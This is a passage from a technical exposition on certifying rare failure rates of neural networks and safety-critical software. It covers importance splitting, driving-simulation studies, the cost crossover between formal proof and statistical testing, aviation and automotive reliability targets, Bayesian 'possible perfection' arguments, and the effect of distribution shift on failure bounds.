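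A violation is easier to check than an estimate of its probability. For the more common failures, the estimates from splitting agreed closely with those from plain sampling. To study the effect of the settings, Webb and colleagues used only properties with failure rates above about 3 × 10⁻⁷, because plain sampling was not accurate enough for a comparison at lower rates. When the program kept a quarter or half of the inputs at each level instead of a tenth, the estimates for rarer failures became less accurate unless the random walks were long.

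Larger inputs also needed longer walks. Walks of 250 steps gave acceptable accuracy for a network that classifies handwritten digits, but a network for CIFAR-10 photographs, which have about four times as many input values, needed more steps. On an image network with about two million parameters, a run of splitting took 5 to 15 minutes, and its estimate agreed with the one from an hour of plain sampling where failures were common enough to compare the two.

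Webb and colleagues also used splitting to track the robustness of a digit-recognition network as it was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network also became more robust to changes of 0.2, but its robustness to changes of 0.3 began to fall after about 20 rounds of training. The proof method used in the training ran out of memory at both 0.2 and 0.3.

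### Failures that the score does not lead to

Splitting finds failures by moving towards higher scores, so it can miss a failure if scores don't rise around it. Suppose a network has two failure regions. The first has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under D, and scores rise gradually towards it. The second has a probability of 10⁻⁶, but it is a small pocket surrounded by inputs with very low scores.

In about 99 runs out of 100, none of the 10,000 starting inputs lies in the pocket. All the copies then climb towards the first region. The random walks can't get into the pocket, because they would have to cross inputs that score below the current level. These runs all give a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹, a thousand times too low. In the remaining run, one starting input lies in the pocket, survives every selection and is copied until its copies replace all the others. The estimate then comes out at about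 10⁻⁴. The average over all the runs is close to the true rate, even though no single run gives an estimate close to it. Three million plain tests would have a 95% chance of hitting the pocket.

Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) discuss this effect, which specialists call "apparent bias", in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*. They prove that splitting is unbiased for any choice of score when it simulates a process that unfolds randomly in time. In that setting, the program copies a run up to the moment it reached the level, then continues the copy with fresh random numbers. But when they repeated the algorithm too few times in their experiments, different scores for the same problem gave confidence intervals that did not overlap. They recommend comparing results from several scores, which is a useful check, although all the scores may miss the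 same region.

Their proof does not cover the version for fixed inputs that Webb and colleagues use. That version is unbiased if the random walks sample each level perfectly, but real walks only approximate this. In *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, a review of methods for critical industrial systems, Bousquet (2024) notes that the walks can also greatly increase the number of simulations. Bousquet argues that certification needs guarantees that hold for the number of simulations an engineer can run, because nobody can tell when a sample is large enough to rely on a guarantee that holds only as the sample size approaches infinity.

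The choice of score therefore matters greatly. Ideally, a higher score would always mean a higher chance of failure from that point on. For collision avoidance, Corso and colleagues report that testers often use the closest distance between the vehicles. Scores that combine several quantities can go wrong if one has much larger values than the others and dominates the result. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) shows that earlier automatic methods for constructing scores are ineffective when a failure is rare because of unlikely timing, and proposes scores that account for the state of the system's timers.

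### Driving simulations

Much of the applied work concerns driving, where crashes are rare and each simulation is slow. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) applied adaptive splitting to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. The simulations lasted up to ten seconds and included five other vehicles on a highway in varying weather. Each simulation was scored by its shortest time to collision, and a score below 0.1 seconds counted as a failure. Failures occurred in about one simulation in 10,000, or once every 1,250 miles.

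For such rare events, splitting reduced the variance up to tenfold compared with plain sampling. Norden and colleagues then trained a generative model on the failures that splitting had found and used it for importance sampling, which reduced the variance about a hundredfold. For events more common than one in 1,000, plain sampling was more efficient than splitting.

The failure rate itself is probably a poor estimate of the rate on real roads. Users had already driven OpenPilot more than ten million miles. At the simulated rate, that distance would include about 8,000 such events, yet Norden and colleagues knew of no publicly discussed incidents. The simulation had no radar, which most of the real cars use, and no human driver to take over. The simulated traffic and weather may also have been harsher than drivers usually meet.

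*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues) replaces the hard levels of splitting with a gradual penalty for inputs far from failure. The method also uses the slope of the score to guide the random walks, and trains a neural network to reshape the input space so that the walks spread out more easily. The table compares it with the other methods, each with the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator runs. The percentages are typical relative errors over ten trials. For the racing cars, they include only the random spread because the true rates were uncertain.

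| Simulated system | Failure rate | Plain sampling | Adaptive splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial test function | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing car, first controller | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
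| Racing car, second controller | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting did very well on the rockets, hardly better than plain sampling on the racing cars, and worse than plain sampling on the hill-climbing car. There the failures form a very irregular region, which the random walks explore badly. The input has only two numbers, so splitting can be unreliable even in few dimensions. Neural bridge sampling had the smallest error throughout, but its theoretical guarantee assumes a large sample and walks that have spread out fully.

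The hill-climbing car also shows how narrow a proof can be. Other researchers had proved that its controller succeeds from every starting position in a range, provided the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, and the controller failed 16 times in a million.

The largest reported speed-ups come from Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the simulated cars around the tested vehicle to make dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments, and used importance weights to recover the crash rate in ordinary traffic. Most moments on the road carry no risk, so the training discards them. Because the other cars drive normally most of the time, few steps change a run's weight, which keeps the weights from becoming extreme.

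The trained traffic raised the crash rate from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.21 × 10⁻³ per test on a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway. To estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic to within 30%, plain sampling needed 190 million tests, while the new method needed about 91,000, or 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Plain sampling would have needed more than 20 million tests on each.

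One variant of the training underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues found this by comparing its estimate with the results of 234 million simulated tests in ordinary traffic. Such a comparison isn't practical on the test tracks. Their tests also varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road, while the OpenPilot failures mostly involved direct sunlight or rain. A crash rate from this method therefore leaves out crashes caused by such conditions.

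Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already use subset simulation (a form of splitting) and random walks in their driving tests, and that scenarios with many variables are the main difficulty. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that the figures reflect real-world outcomes.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two learned sampling methods to a commercial self-driving truck system for the first time. Both found failures in simulation where plain sampling had found none. The paper then grouped the failures by the pattern of sensor noise that caused them, so that engineers could reproduce each kind in other scenarios. Engineers can rerun and fix these failures even if the sampling method has missed others and underestimates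 the failure rate.

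## At what failure rate does proof become cheaper than testing?

Let c be the time one test takes and V the time a proof takes, both in seconds. In V seconds a tester can run V/c tests. If none of them fails, the zero-failure bound certifies, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of about

θ* = 3 / (V/c) = 3c/V.

The proof takes less time than testing only when the tolerance is below θ*. It also establishes the stronger claim that no input in the set fails. At other confidence levels, ln(1/δ) replaces the 3, so θ* is 4.6c/V at 99% confidence and 13.8c/V when δ is one in a million.

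If each test takes a millisecond and a proof takes ten minutes, testing and proof take equally long at a tolerated failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Testing takes three seconds for a tolerated rate of 10⁻³ and 35 days for 10⁻⁹, while the proof takes ten minutes in both cases.

### Small networks

Webb and colleagues ran the six-input CollisionDetection network ten billion times in about three minutes, or once every 18 nanoseconds on average. One second of testing without a failure is therefore enough to certify a failure rate below about 5 × 10⁻⁸.

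The nearest match in the 2026 verification competition is ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs but 300 ReLUs instead of 19. Ladner and colleagues list running times for α,β-CROWN of less than four seconds for most of the ACAS Xu proofs, with two seconds being typical, and 12.9 seconds for one of the harder ones. These times exclude about 5.6 seconds for starting the program.

An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 parameters, which puts it between two networks that Webb and colleagues timed in size. The larger, a digit classifier with about 270,000 parameters, took 240 nanoseconds per run. If an ACAS Xu run takes between 18 and 240 nanoseconds, testing takes as long as a two-second proof at a tolerance somewhere between 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 4 × 10⁻⁷. At a tolerance of 0.001, testing takes less than a millisecond, so the proof takes thousands of times longer. At 10⁻⁹, testing takes between one and twelve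 minutes, compared with two seconds for the proof.

If a proof tool also takes about two seconds on the smaller CollisionDetection network, the eight violations that random testing missed there occur at roughly a hundredth of the failure rate at which proof and testing take equal time. Random testing finds most of the other violations almost immediately.

### Image networks

Larger networks take longer to run, which raises the failure rate at which proof becomes faster than testing. At the 70.9 milliseconds per image that Baluta and colleagues cite for a 152-layer network, an hour allows about 50,000 tests. If all pass, they certify a failure rate below about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

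VGG16, the largest image network in the competition, needs a similar amount of arithmetic per image. Even if proofs took an average of 20 minutes, the maximum allowed, they would need less computation than testing for tolerated failure rates below about 2 × 10⁻⁴. Proofs that cover larger changes to the image might take far longer, though.

The CIFAR-100 photographs allow a rough comparison of testing and proof times for medium-sized networks. Webb and colleagues ran a network with about two million parameters five million times in an hour, or 0.72 milliseconds per run. The competition's two CIFAR-100 networks have 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. On the smaller one, many of α,β-CROWN's proofs took about 19 seconds.

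| Network | Time per test | Time per proof | Crossing point at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 18–240 ns | 2 s | 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.72 ms | 19 s | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| VGG16 photographs | 70.9 ms | 20 min | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

These figures could be off by a factor of ten or more, because the times per test come from similar networks on older hardware, while the proof times come from machines rented in 2026. Faster testing lowers the crossing point in proportion. If running VGG16 on large batches cut the average time per image to one millisecond, the crossing point would fall to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

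### The two-ReLU network again

The network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, allows an exact comparison of testing and proof. Its largest output is 2. The property y ≤ 2 − 2h is therefore false for every h above zero, but when h is small, only a small fraction of inputs violate it.

The violating inputs lie in three of the four triangles formed by the square's diagonals. For h up to 1, their areas are as follows.

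- In the right-hand triangle, y = 2x₁, so the property fails where x₁ is above 1 − h. This strip has an area of 2h − h².
- In the upper triangle, y = x₁ + x₂, and the property fails in a small triangle at the corner (1, 1), with an area of h².
- The lower triangle is a mirror image of the upper one and adds another h².

The total is 2h + h². The square has an area of 4, so with uniform inputs the failure rate is

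p = h/2 + h²/4.

A tester needs 1/p tests on average to see the first failure, or about 2/h when h is small. The table assumes 18 nanoseconds per test.

| h | Failure rate | Average tests until the first failure | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 5.3 × 10⁻² | 19 | under 1 µs |
| 10⁻³ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 | 36 µs |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 million | 0.04 s |
| 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 billion | 36 s |
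| 10⁻¹² | 5.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 trillion | 10 hours |

Exact analysis takes the same four cases for every h. Once the verifier knows that the overall maximum is 2, it can settle the property for all values of h. A tester who has seen two billion clean tests still can't tell whether the limit is 2, which the network respects, or 2 − 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which it violates. (For h below about 3 × 10⁻⁸, both methods need 64-bit numbers, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds 2 − 2h to 2.)

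Adding inputs can make failures much rarer. If we add the outputs of five copies of the network, each with its own two inputs, the largest possible sum is 10. The property that the sum is at most 9.8 fails only when all five copies are near their maximum, which happens for about 3 inputs in a billion. A single copy exceeds 1.8, which is also 0.2 below its maximum, for one input in 19. Adding inputs doesn't change the number of clean tests needed for a given tolerance, but it can make those tests far less likely to find a violation of the same size.

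The combined network has ten ReLUs and 1,024 sign patterns. A verifier that detected that the copies share no inputs could check them separately, in 20 cases. One that checked every pattern would need 1,024 cases, or about 10³⁰ with 50 copies. Proof time therefore depends on how well the verifier uses the network's structure as well as on the network's size.

### What drives each cost

| Factor | Effect on testing | Effect on proof |
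|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | None on the tests needed for a given rate | Can be severe if the tool splits input ranges |
| Unstable ReLUs | None, apart from the time per run | Each can double the number of cases |
| Time per run | Proportional | Indirect: larger networks usually take longer to bound |
| Tolerance θ | Proportional to 1/θ | None |
| Confidence 1 − δ | Proportional to ln(1/δ) | None |
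| Margin by which the property holds | None | A narrow margin needs tighter bounds or more splits |
| Several properties | One set of tests can serve all that share an input distribution | Usually a separate proof for each |
| Retraining | New tests, and more of them if the overall confidence has to stay the same | A new proof, which may take more or less time than the last |

Proof times vary widely even among networks of the same size. α,β-CROWN's proofs on ACAS Xu took from 0.26 seconds to at least 12.9 seconds. Proof times also depend on the tool. One image-robustness proof in the 2026 competition took 14 seconds with NeuralSAT, 69 with α,β-CROWN and 246 with Vibecheck.

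ReluSplitter adds unstable ReLUs to a network without changing its function, which isolates their effect. The competition allowed three times the usual limit for these rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 problems in the benchmark, while PyRAT solved 94.

Retraining makes testing more expensive relative to proof if the developer releases the first version that passes. Suppose a developer trains up to 100 versions and tests each at 95% confidence. A bad version then has up to 100 chances to pass. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each test run must use δ = 0.05/100, which raises the number of clean tests from 3/θ to 7.6/θ. A valid proof carries no such risk, however many versions came before. Both methods may need up to 100 runs, so repetition alone doesn't change the ratio of their costs, but the stricter tests raise the crossing point from 3c/V to 7.6c/V.

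### When the comparison breaks down

The formula compares the time needed to prove that a property always holds with the time needed to show by testing that it rarely fails, but sometimes only the second claim is true. In the CIFAR-100 benchmark, tools found counterexamples for 33 of 200 problems. Those properties cannot be proved because they are false, but the violating inputs may be so rare that a tester could still certify a low failure rate.

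The number of proofs needed also depends on the question. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a random disturbance changes the network's answer on a photograph drawn at random from a set of 10,000. The tester can draw a new photograph for every test, so 30,000 clean tests are enough to certify a rate of 10⁻⁴. At 0.72 milliseconds per test, that takes 22 seconds. A verifier has to prove local robustness for each photograph separately, which takes more than two days at 19 seconds per proof. Proof is therefore faster than testing only for failure rates below about 10⁻⁸. But the proofs would cover every disturbance of every photograph, including those an attacker would choose.

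A proof attempt can also time out. Even Vibecheck, the best tool on the TinyImageNet benchmark in 2026, left 22 of the 200 problems undecided. No tool proved any of the 45 properties of the competition's traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, and the other nine remain undecided.

V should therefore include the time lost on failed attempts. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image networks to be easier to verify. One of them, the wide CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2, had 6,028 successful proofs and 1,433 timeouts of 1,000 seconds each. The timeouts add an average of 238 seconds to each successful proof. If a successful attempt took 20 seconds by itself, including the timeouts would lower the crossing point by a factor of about 13.

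An unfinished series of tests is still useful if every test so far has passed. After 1,000 seconds at 0.72 milliseconds per test, a tester would have about 1.4 million results and could certify a failure rate below about 2 × 10⁻⁶. As long as no test has failed, the tester can stop after any number of tests n and use the bound 3/n, without fixing n beforehand. The bound is wrong only if a network with failure rate p passes its first 3/p tests, and the chance of that is at most about 5%.

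Because V is unknown in advance, a developer may prefer to run both methods at once, giving each half the computing power, and stop when the proof is complete or enough tests have passed for the tolerance. If halving the computing power doubles each method's running time, this takes at most twice as long as the faster method alone, and it avoids an open-ended wait for a proof.

Adding processors usually speeds up testing more than it speeds up a single proof. With 100 processors, a tester can run almost 100 times as many tests per second. A verifier can also work on many cases at once, but it has to compute the first bounds before it can split the problem, and some branches finish long before others. If a tenth of the work in a proof has to be done in sequence, 100 processors make the proof only about nine times faster, and the failure rate at which proof and testing take equal time falls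 to about a tenth of its earlier value. For a large collection of separate proofs, such as one for each of 10,000 photographs, each processor can take a share of the proofs, and the advantage of testing largely disappears.

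## Can testing support a claim of one failure in a billion hours?

The US Federal Aviation Administration calls a failure catastrophic if it would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. It requires such failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of an aircraft type, and it gives a figure of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) explains this figure using a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft can fail catastrophically in 100 different ways, a rate of 10⁻⁹ for each way gives about one catastrophe in the fleet's lifetime, so the figure is somewhat looser than the requirement that nobody expect one.

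*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that the requirement excludes software faults. The guidelines for airborne software prescribe development and checking procedures instead of a numerical limit, because the committee behind the guidelines found no method that could estimate such small probabilities with enough confidence.

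The table applies the clean-run formula to several targets, with the time for a single machine in brackets.

| System | Target | Clean operation needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown software at the Sizewell B nuclear plant | 10⁻³ per demand | 3,000 demands |
| Aircraft, major failure | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| Aircraft, hazardous failure | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
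| Aircraft, catastrophic failure | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) |
| Safety processor for urban trains | 10⁻¹² per hour | 3 trillion hours (342 million years) |

### A billion hours on the test bench

Butler and Finelli worked through this arithmetic in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the first failure takes a billion hours on average, or 114,000 years on one machine. Their example is ten times stricter, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, so the average wait is 1.14 million years. Testing ten machines at once reduces the wait to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 reduces it to 114 years. They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

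The targets are per hour, but a control program may read its sensors ten times a second, which gives it 36,000 inputs an hour. A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is then equivalent to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per input. Certifying that rate takes about 10¹⁴ tests without a failure. If each test lasts a tenth of a second, as in operation, the tests again take 342,000 years.

A small neural network can run much faster than that. At the 18 to 240 nanoseconds per run assumed earlier for an ACAS Xu network, 10¹⁴ runs would take one processor three weeks to ten months. The obstacle is then the input distribution, which would have to match real flights closely enough to include dangerous situations that have a probability of 10⁻¹³. No collection of flight records is large enough to check this. Importance sampling and splitting need fewer simulated tests but depend on the same distribution.

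Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic about small programs. Showing a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁶ per run with 99% confidence takes 4.6 million tests without a failure, which is practical. Showing the same rate per hour takes 4.6 million hours of testing, which Ashmore says "is stretching the bounds of plausibility". Some programs have few enough inputs to test them all. Ashmore's test system ran 320 cases a second on each processor core, so in less than a day 32 cores could cover all 134 million inputs of a program that takes three 8-bit integers and three on-off flags. If the program keeps no memory between runs, passing all these tests amounts to an exhaustive proof. An ACAS Xu network takes five 32-bit numbers, which allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, too many to test this way.

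### Repairs and independently written versions

Developers usually repair a fault when they find it, so the failure rate tends to fall during testing. Reliability-growth models extrapolate this trend. Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from six programs. In one program, the rate fell from 0.98 failures per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach their target failure rate after 23 repairs. But rare faults take a long time to appear, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the estimates range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

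Littlewood and Strigini saw similar diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, the expected time to the next one was 289 seconds, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the expected time was 1,054 seconds, and testing had taken 70 times that long.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) therefore describes a conservative approach for critical software that treats the repaired program as new and counts only the failure-free tests since the last repair. The same applies to a retrained network, because its output may have changed for any input.

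Separate teams could also write several versions of a program, with the system taking the majority output. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million executions, and the system fails when at least two fail on the same execution. If the failures are independent, the system fails in about 3 × 10⁻¹² of executions, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one execution a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the hourly probability of failure could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

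John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others for every programmer to handle. Networks trained on the same data also share an obvious source of errors.

Testers also cannot establish that the versions' failures are independent at the level they need. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 10⁵ hours and joint failures occur once in 10⁷ hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. A tester who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

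### What a clean record allows one to expect

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should expect after a program has run for t₀ hours without a failure. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior distribution over the possible failure rates and updates it with the test results. For an observer who initially treats all rates as equally likely, the probability that the next t hours are also free of failures is

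t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The program therefore has a 50% chance of running for as long again without failing, and a 9% chance of running ten times as long. To have a 50% chance of running another billion hours without failing, it must already have run a billion hours without a failure.

An observer with a favourable prior can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure and must have an even chance of lasting a million hours. To conclude that it does, the observer must have given it about a 46% chance before the test, so the test adds only about four percentage points.

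Rushby considers statistical testing feasible for failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴, which matches practice in the nuclear industry. When the Sizewell B plant was being licensed, experts agreed that the evidence for its shutdown software supported 10⁻³ but not the 10⁻⁴ originally required, and a review of the whole plant found 10⁻³ sufficient. British guidelines at the time did not let anyone assume a rate better than 10⁻⁴ for such software. Littlewood reports that after the plant was licensed, engineers tested the software on the scale needed to support 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence, which is about 46,000 demands without a failure.

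The lowest failure rate that testing can support depends on how long a realistic test takes, so it is much lower for a small network than for software that needs a simulated reactor emergency for each test.

### Cars

For cars, the usual benchmark is the human driver. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 25 miles per hour, that is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, about 270 times the aircraft figure.

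| Claim about deaths, at 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Rate is below the human rate, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 518 years |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not demonstrate safety before cars went on sale. At the time, Google's 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. By June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is almost exactly the distance in the first row of the table. However, we can't tell from Waymo's comparison with human drivers that nobody died, because it combines deaths with serious injuries. A single death would raise the required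 distance to about 435 million miles.

The evidence on serious crashes is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures work out to three such crashes in 271.3 million miles, compared with about 58 for human drivers. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. Fewer miles are enough to show this difference because these crashes are more common than deaths and it is far larger than the 20% in Kalra and Paddock's example.

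Waymo compiled these figures itself, from crash reports it must file with the US road safety regulator. Peer-reviewed journals have published its methods, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers the first 56.7 million miles. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and the cities have little snow. Waymo approves new software releases over time, so a bound from the combined mileage does not strictly apply to the current version.

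These miles come from a ride-hailing service, so most of the evidence was gathered after release, as Kalra and Paddock had expected. At 25 miles per hour, the total is about 11 million hours, roughly 1% of a billion.

### Possible perfection

A component may also survive a fleet's lifetime because it has no faults. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, compare claims about failure rate with claims that a program is fault-free, using an airliner type that makes 3.6 million flights. If a critical program fails on average once in ten million flights, it has a 70% chance of completing all 3.6 million without a failure. If the program has a 90% probability of being fault-free, that chance is at least 90%, however many flights the fleet makes.

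Littlewood proposed using this probability in safety calculations, and Rushby calls the idea "possible perfection". A fault-free component never fails, so

expected failure rate = P(faulty) × failure rate if faulty.

The probability of a fault describes what an assessor knows, since the component either has a fault or does not. Rushby argues that this probability explains what software standards can achieve. The airborne software guidelines list 65 objectives for software whose failure would be hazardous and 66 for software whose failure would be catastrophic. It is hard to see how one extra objective could reduce a failure rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the extra objective could make a fault less likely.

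Suppose an assessor gives a component a probability of 0.9 of being fault-free and believes that, if faulty, it fails on one input in 10,000. The expected failure rate before testing is 10⁻⁵. A faulty component would pass 10,000 random tests with a probability of about 0.37, while a fault-free one would always pass. After 10,000 clean tests,

P(faulty) = (0.1 × 0.37) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.039,

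and the expected failure rate is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. An assessor who started with all failure rates equally likely would expect about 10⁻⁴.

With more testing, the result soon looks too optimistic. After 100,000 clean tests, the expected failure rate is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, although without a prior the same tests support only an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵. The expected rate is this low because the calculation assumes that a faulty component fails at a rate of exactly 10⁻⁴, and 100,000 tests would almost certainly have revealed such a fault. If faulty components instead failed once in 100,000 inputs, the expected rate would be 4 × 10⁻⁷, almost 800 times higher.

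### When the prior is in dispute

Littlewood and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid such assumptions. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as a probability of 0.9 that the component is fault-free. The method then finds the worst result from any complete prior consistent with those beliefs.

In this case, the worst result comes from a faulty component with a failure rate of about 1/n, where n is the number of clean tests. A much higher rate would probably have shown up in the tests, and a much lower one would cause few failures. The expected failure rate is therefore at most about 0.039/n. The example with 10,000 tests happens to use almost exactly the worst rate, so its answer of 4 × 10⁻⁶ is an upper bound whatever a faulty component's failure rate. However, the answer of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 100,000 tests depends on the failure rate assumed for a faulty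 component.

The result still depends on the probability of being fault-free.

| Prior probability of being fault-free | Highest expected failure rate after 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.9 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.01 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0 | No limit |

The last row has no limit because the worst prior in that case is certainty that the failure rate is high, and no test result can change that certainty. An assessor in that position has to justify some other prior belief, such as a 90% chance that the rate is below 10⁻³.

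The same formula works for hours. With a prior probability of 0.9, reaching an expected rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes about 39 million failure-free hours, and with 0.99 it takes 3.7 million. Both figures are far below the three billion hours needed for a 95% bound, although an expected rate is not the same as a bound. Even 3.7 million hours would take one machine about 420 years.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher describes reworking Kalra and Paddock's problem to ask how much driving adds to a developer's existing confidence. The researcher reports that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how confident the developer was beforehand.

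### Can a learned component be fault-free?

For many learned components, the probability of being fault-free is zero. The CIFAR-10 networks described earlier, which were trained to be easy to verify, misclassify at least about 15% of ordinary test images, so they have faults as image classifiers. A claim of perfection is plausible only for a narrower property. Bertolino and Strigini say that a probability above 90% can be plausible for a very simple, very carefully checked program being fault-free, or for a program being free of a specific kind of failure that a formal proof rules out. A proved limit on one ACAS Xu score is a claim about a specific kind of failure.

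Without a proof, an assessor could look at how often similar claims have turned out to be true. The ACAS Xu results, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, suggest a starting probability of about 0.75 for a similar property of a similar network. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if n earlier products of the same process were all successful, an observer with no other information should give the next one a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is 0.9 after eight successes and 0.99 after 98. But somebody has to establish that the earlier products were fault-free, and Bertolino and Strigini note that hardly any such statistics exist.

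With a proof, the remaining doubt is whether it is valid and covers the program in use. Rushby suggests that careful work could reduce the probabilities of a wrongly formalised property and of a gap between the proof and the running program to about 10⁻⁴ each, and the probability of a verifier error to 10⁻⁵. These figures are judgements rather than measured frequencies.

The figure for the verifier looks too optimistic for neural networks. Rushby means it for tools that have a small, trusted core or whose proofs are checked by a separate program. Neural-network verifiers do not generally offer this yet, and two of them reported false proofs in the 2025 competition. Rushby's figures also leave out wrong requirements, even though Rushby regards them as the main source of failure in safety-critical systems.

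A proof can also help when the main component is too complex to verify. Littlewood considers a safety system with a complex main program and a simple backup. If a faulty backup always fails when the main program does, which is the worst case, then

P(system fails) = P(main program fails) × P(backup is faulty).

Tests might show that the main program fails with probability 10⁻⁴ per demand, and a proof might justify a probability of 0.01 that the backup has a fault. Multiplying the two gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per demand for the whole system. With Rushby's figure of 10⁻⁴ for both, the result is 10⁻⁸.

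The multiplication is valid only if the main program is no more likely to fail when the backup has a fault. This is easier to defend than the assumption that two versions fail independently, because a hard input can make both versions fail at once but cannot put a fault into the backup. A single misunderstanding of the requirements could still affect both programs. Rushby allows for this by including a probability that both fail for a common reason. If that probability is one in a million, the expected failure rate of the whole system is at least 10⁻⁶, however good the figures for each program are.

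## What does a failure rate mean when inputs change or an adversary picks them?

A failure rate holds for one input distribution D. In use, a component gets its inputs from another distribution D′, and a bound for D carries over only if the two are similar enough. Let r(x) = D′(x)/D(x), so that r(x) is 5 if x is five times as likely in use as in the tests, and suppose that r(x) is never above M. An input violates the property or satisfies it however often it occurs, so the failure rate in use is

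p′ = sum of D′(x) over all violating x = sum of r(x)·D(x) ≤ M · sum of D(x) = M·p.

For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums. With M = 1,000, a bound of 10⁻⁶ on D becomes a bound of 10⁻³ in use. To guarantee 10⁻⁶ in use, the tester would have to show 10⁻⁹ on D, which takes three billion tests without a failure instead of three million.

The failure rate can rise by the full factor M if all the failures lie where the ratio is highest. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested on few snowy drives but whose owner drives only in snow. Suppose that 0.1% of the test drives are snowy and that the owner's drives resemble those snowy ones, so that M is 1,000. A car that fails on one snowy drive in a thousand, and never in other weather, has a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ in the tests and 10⁻³ for this owner.

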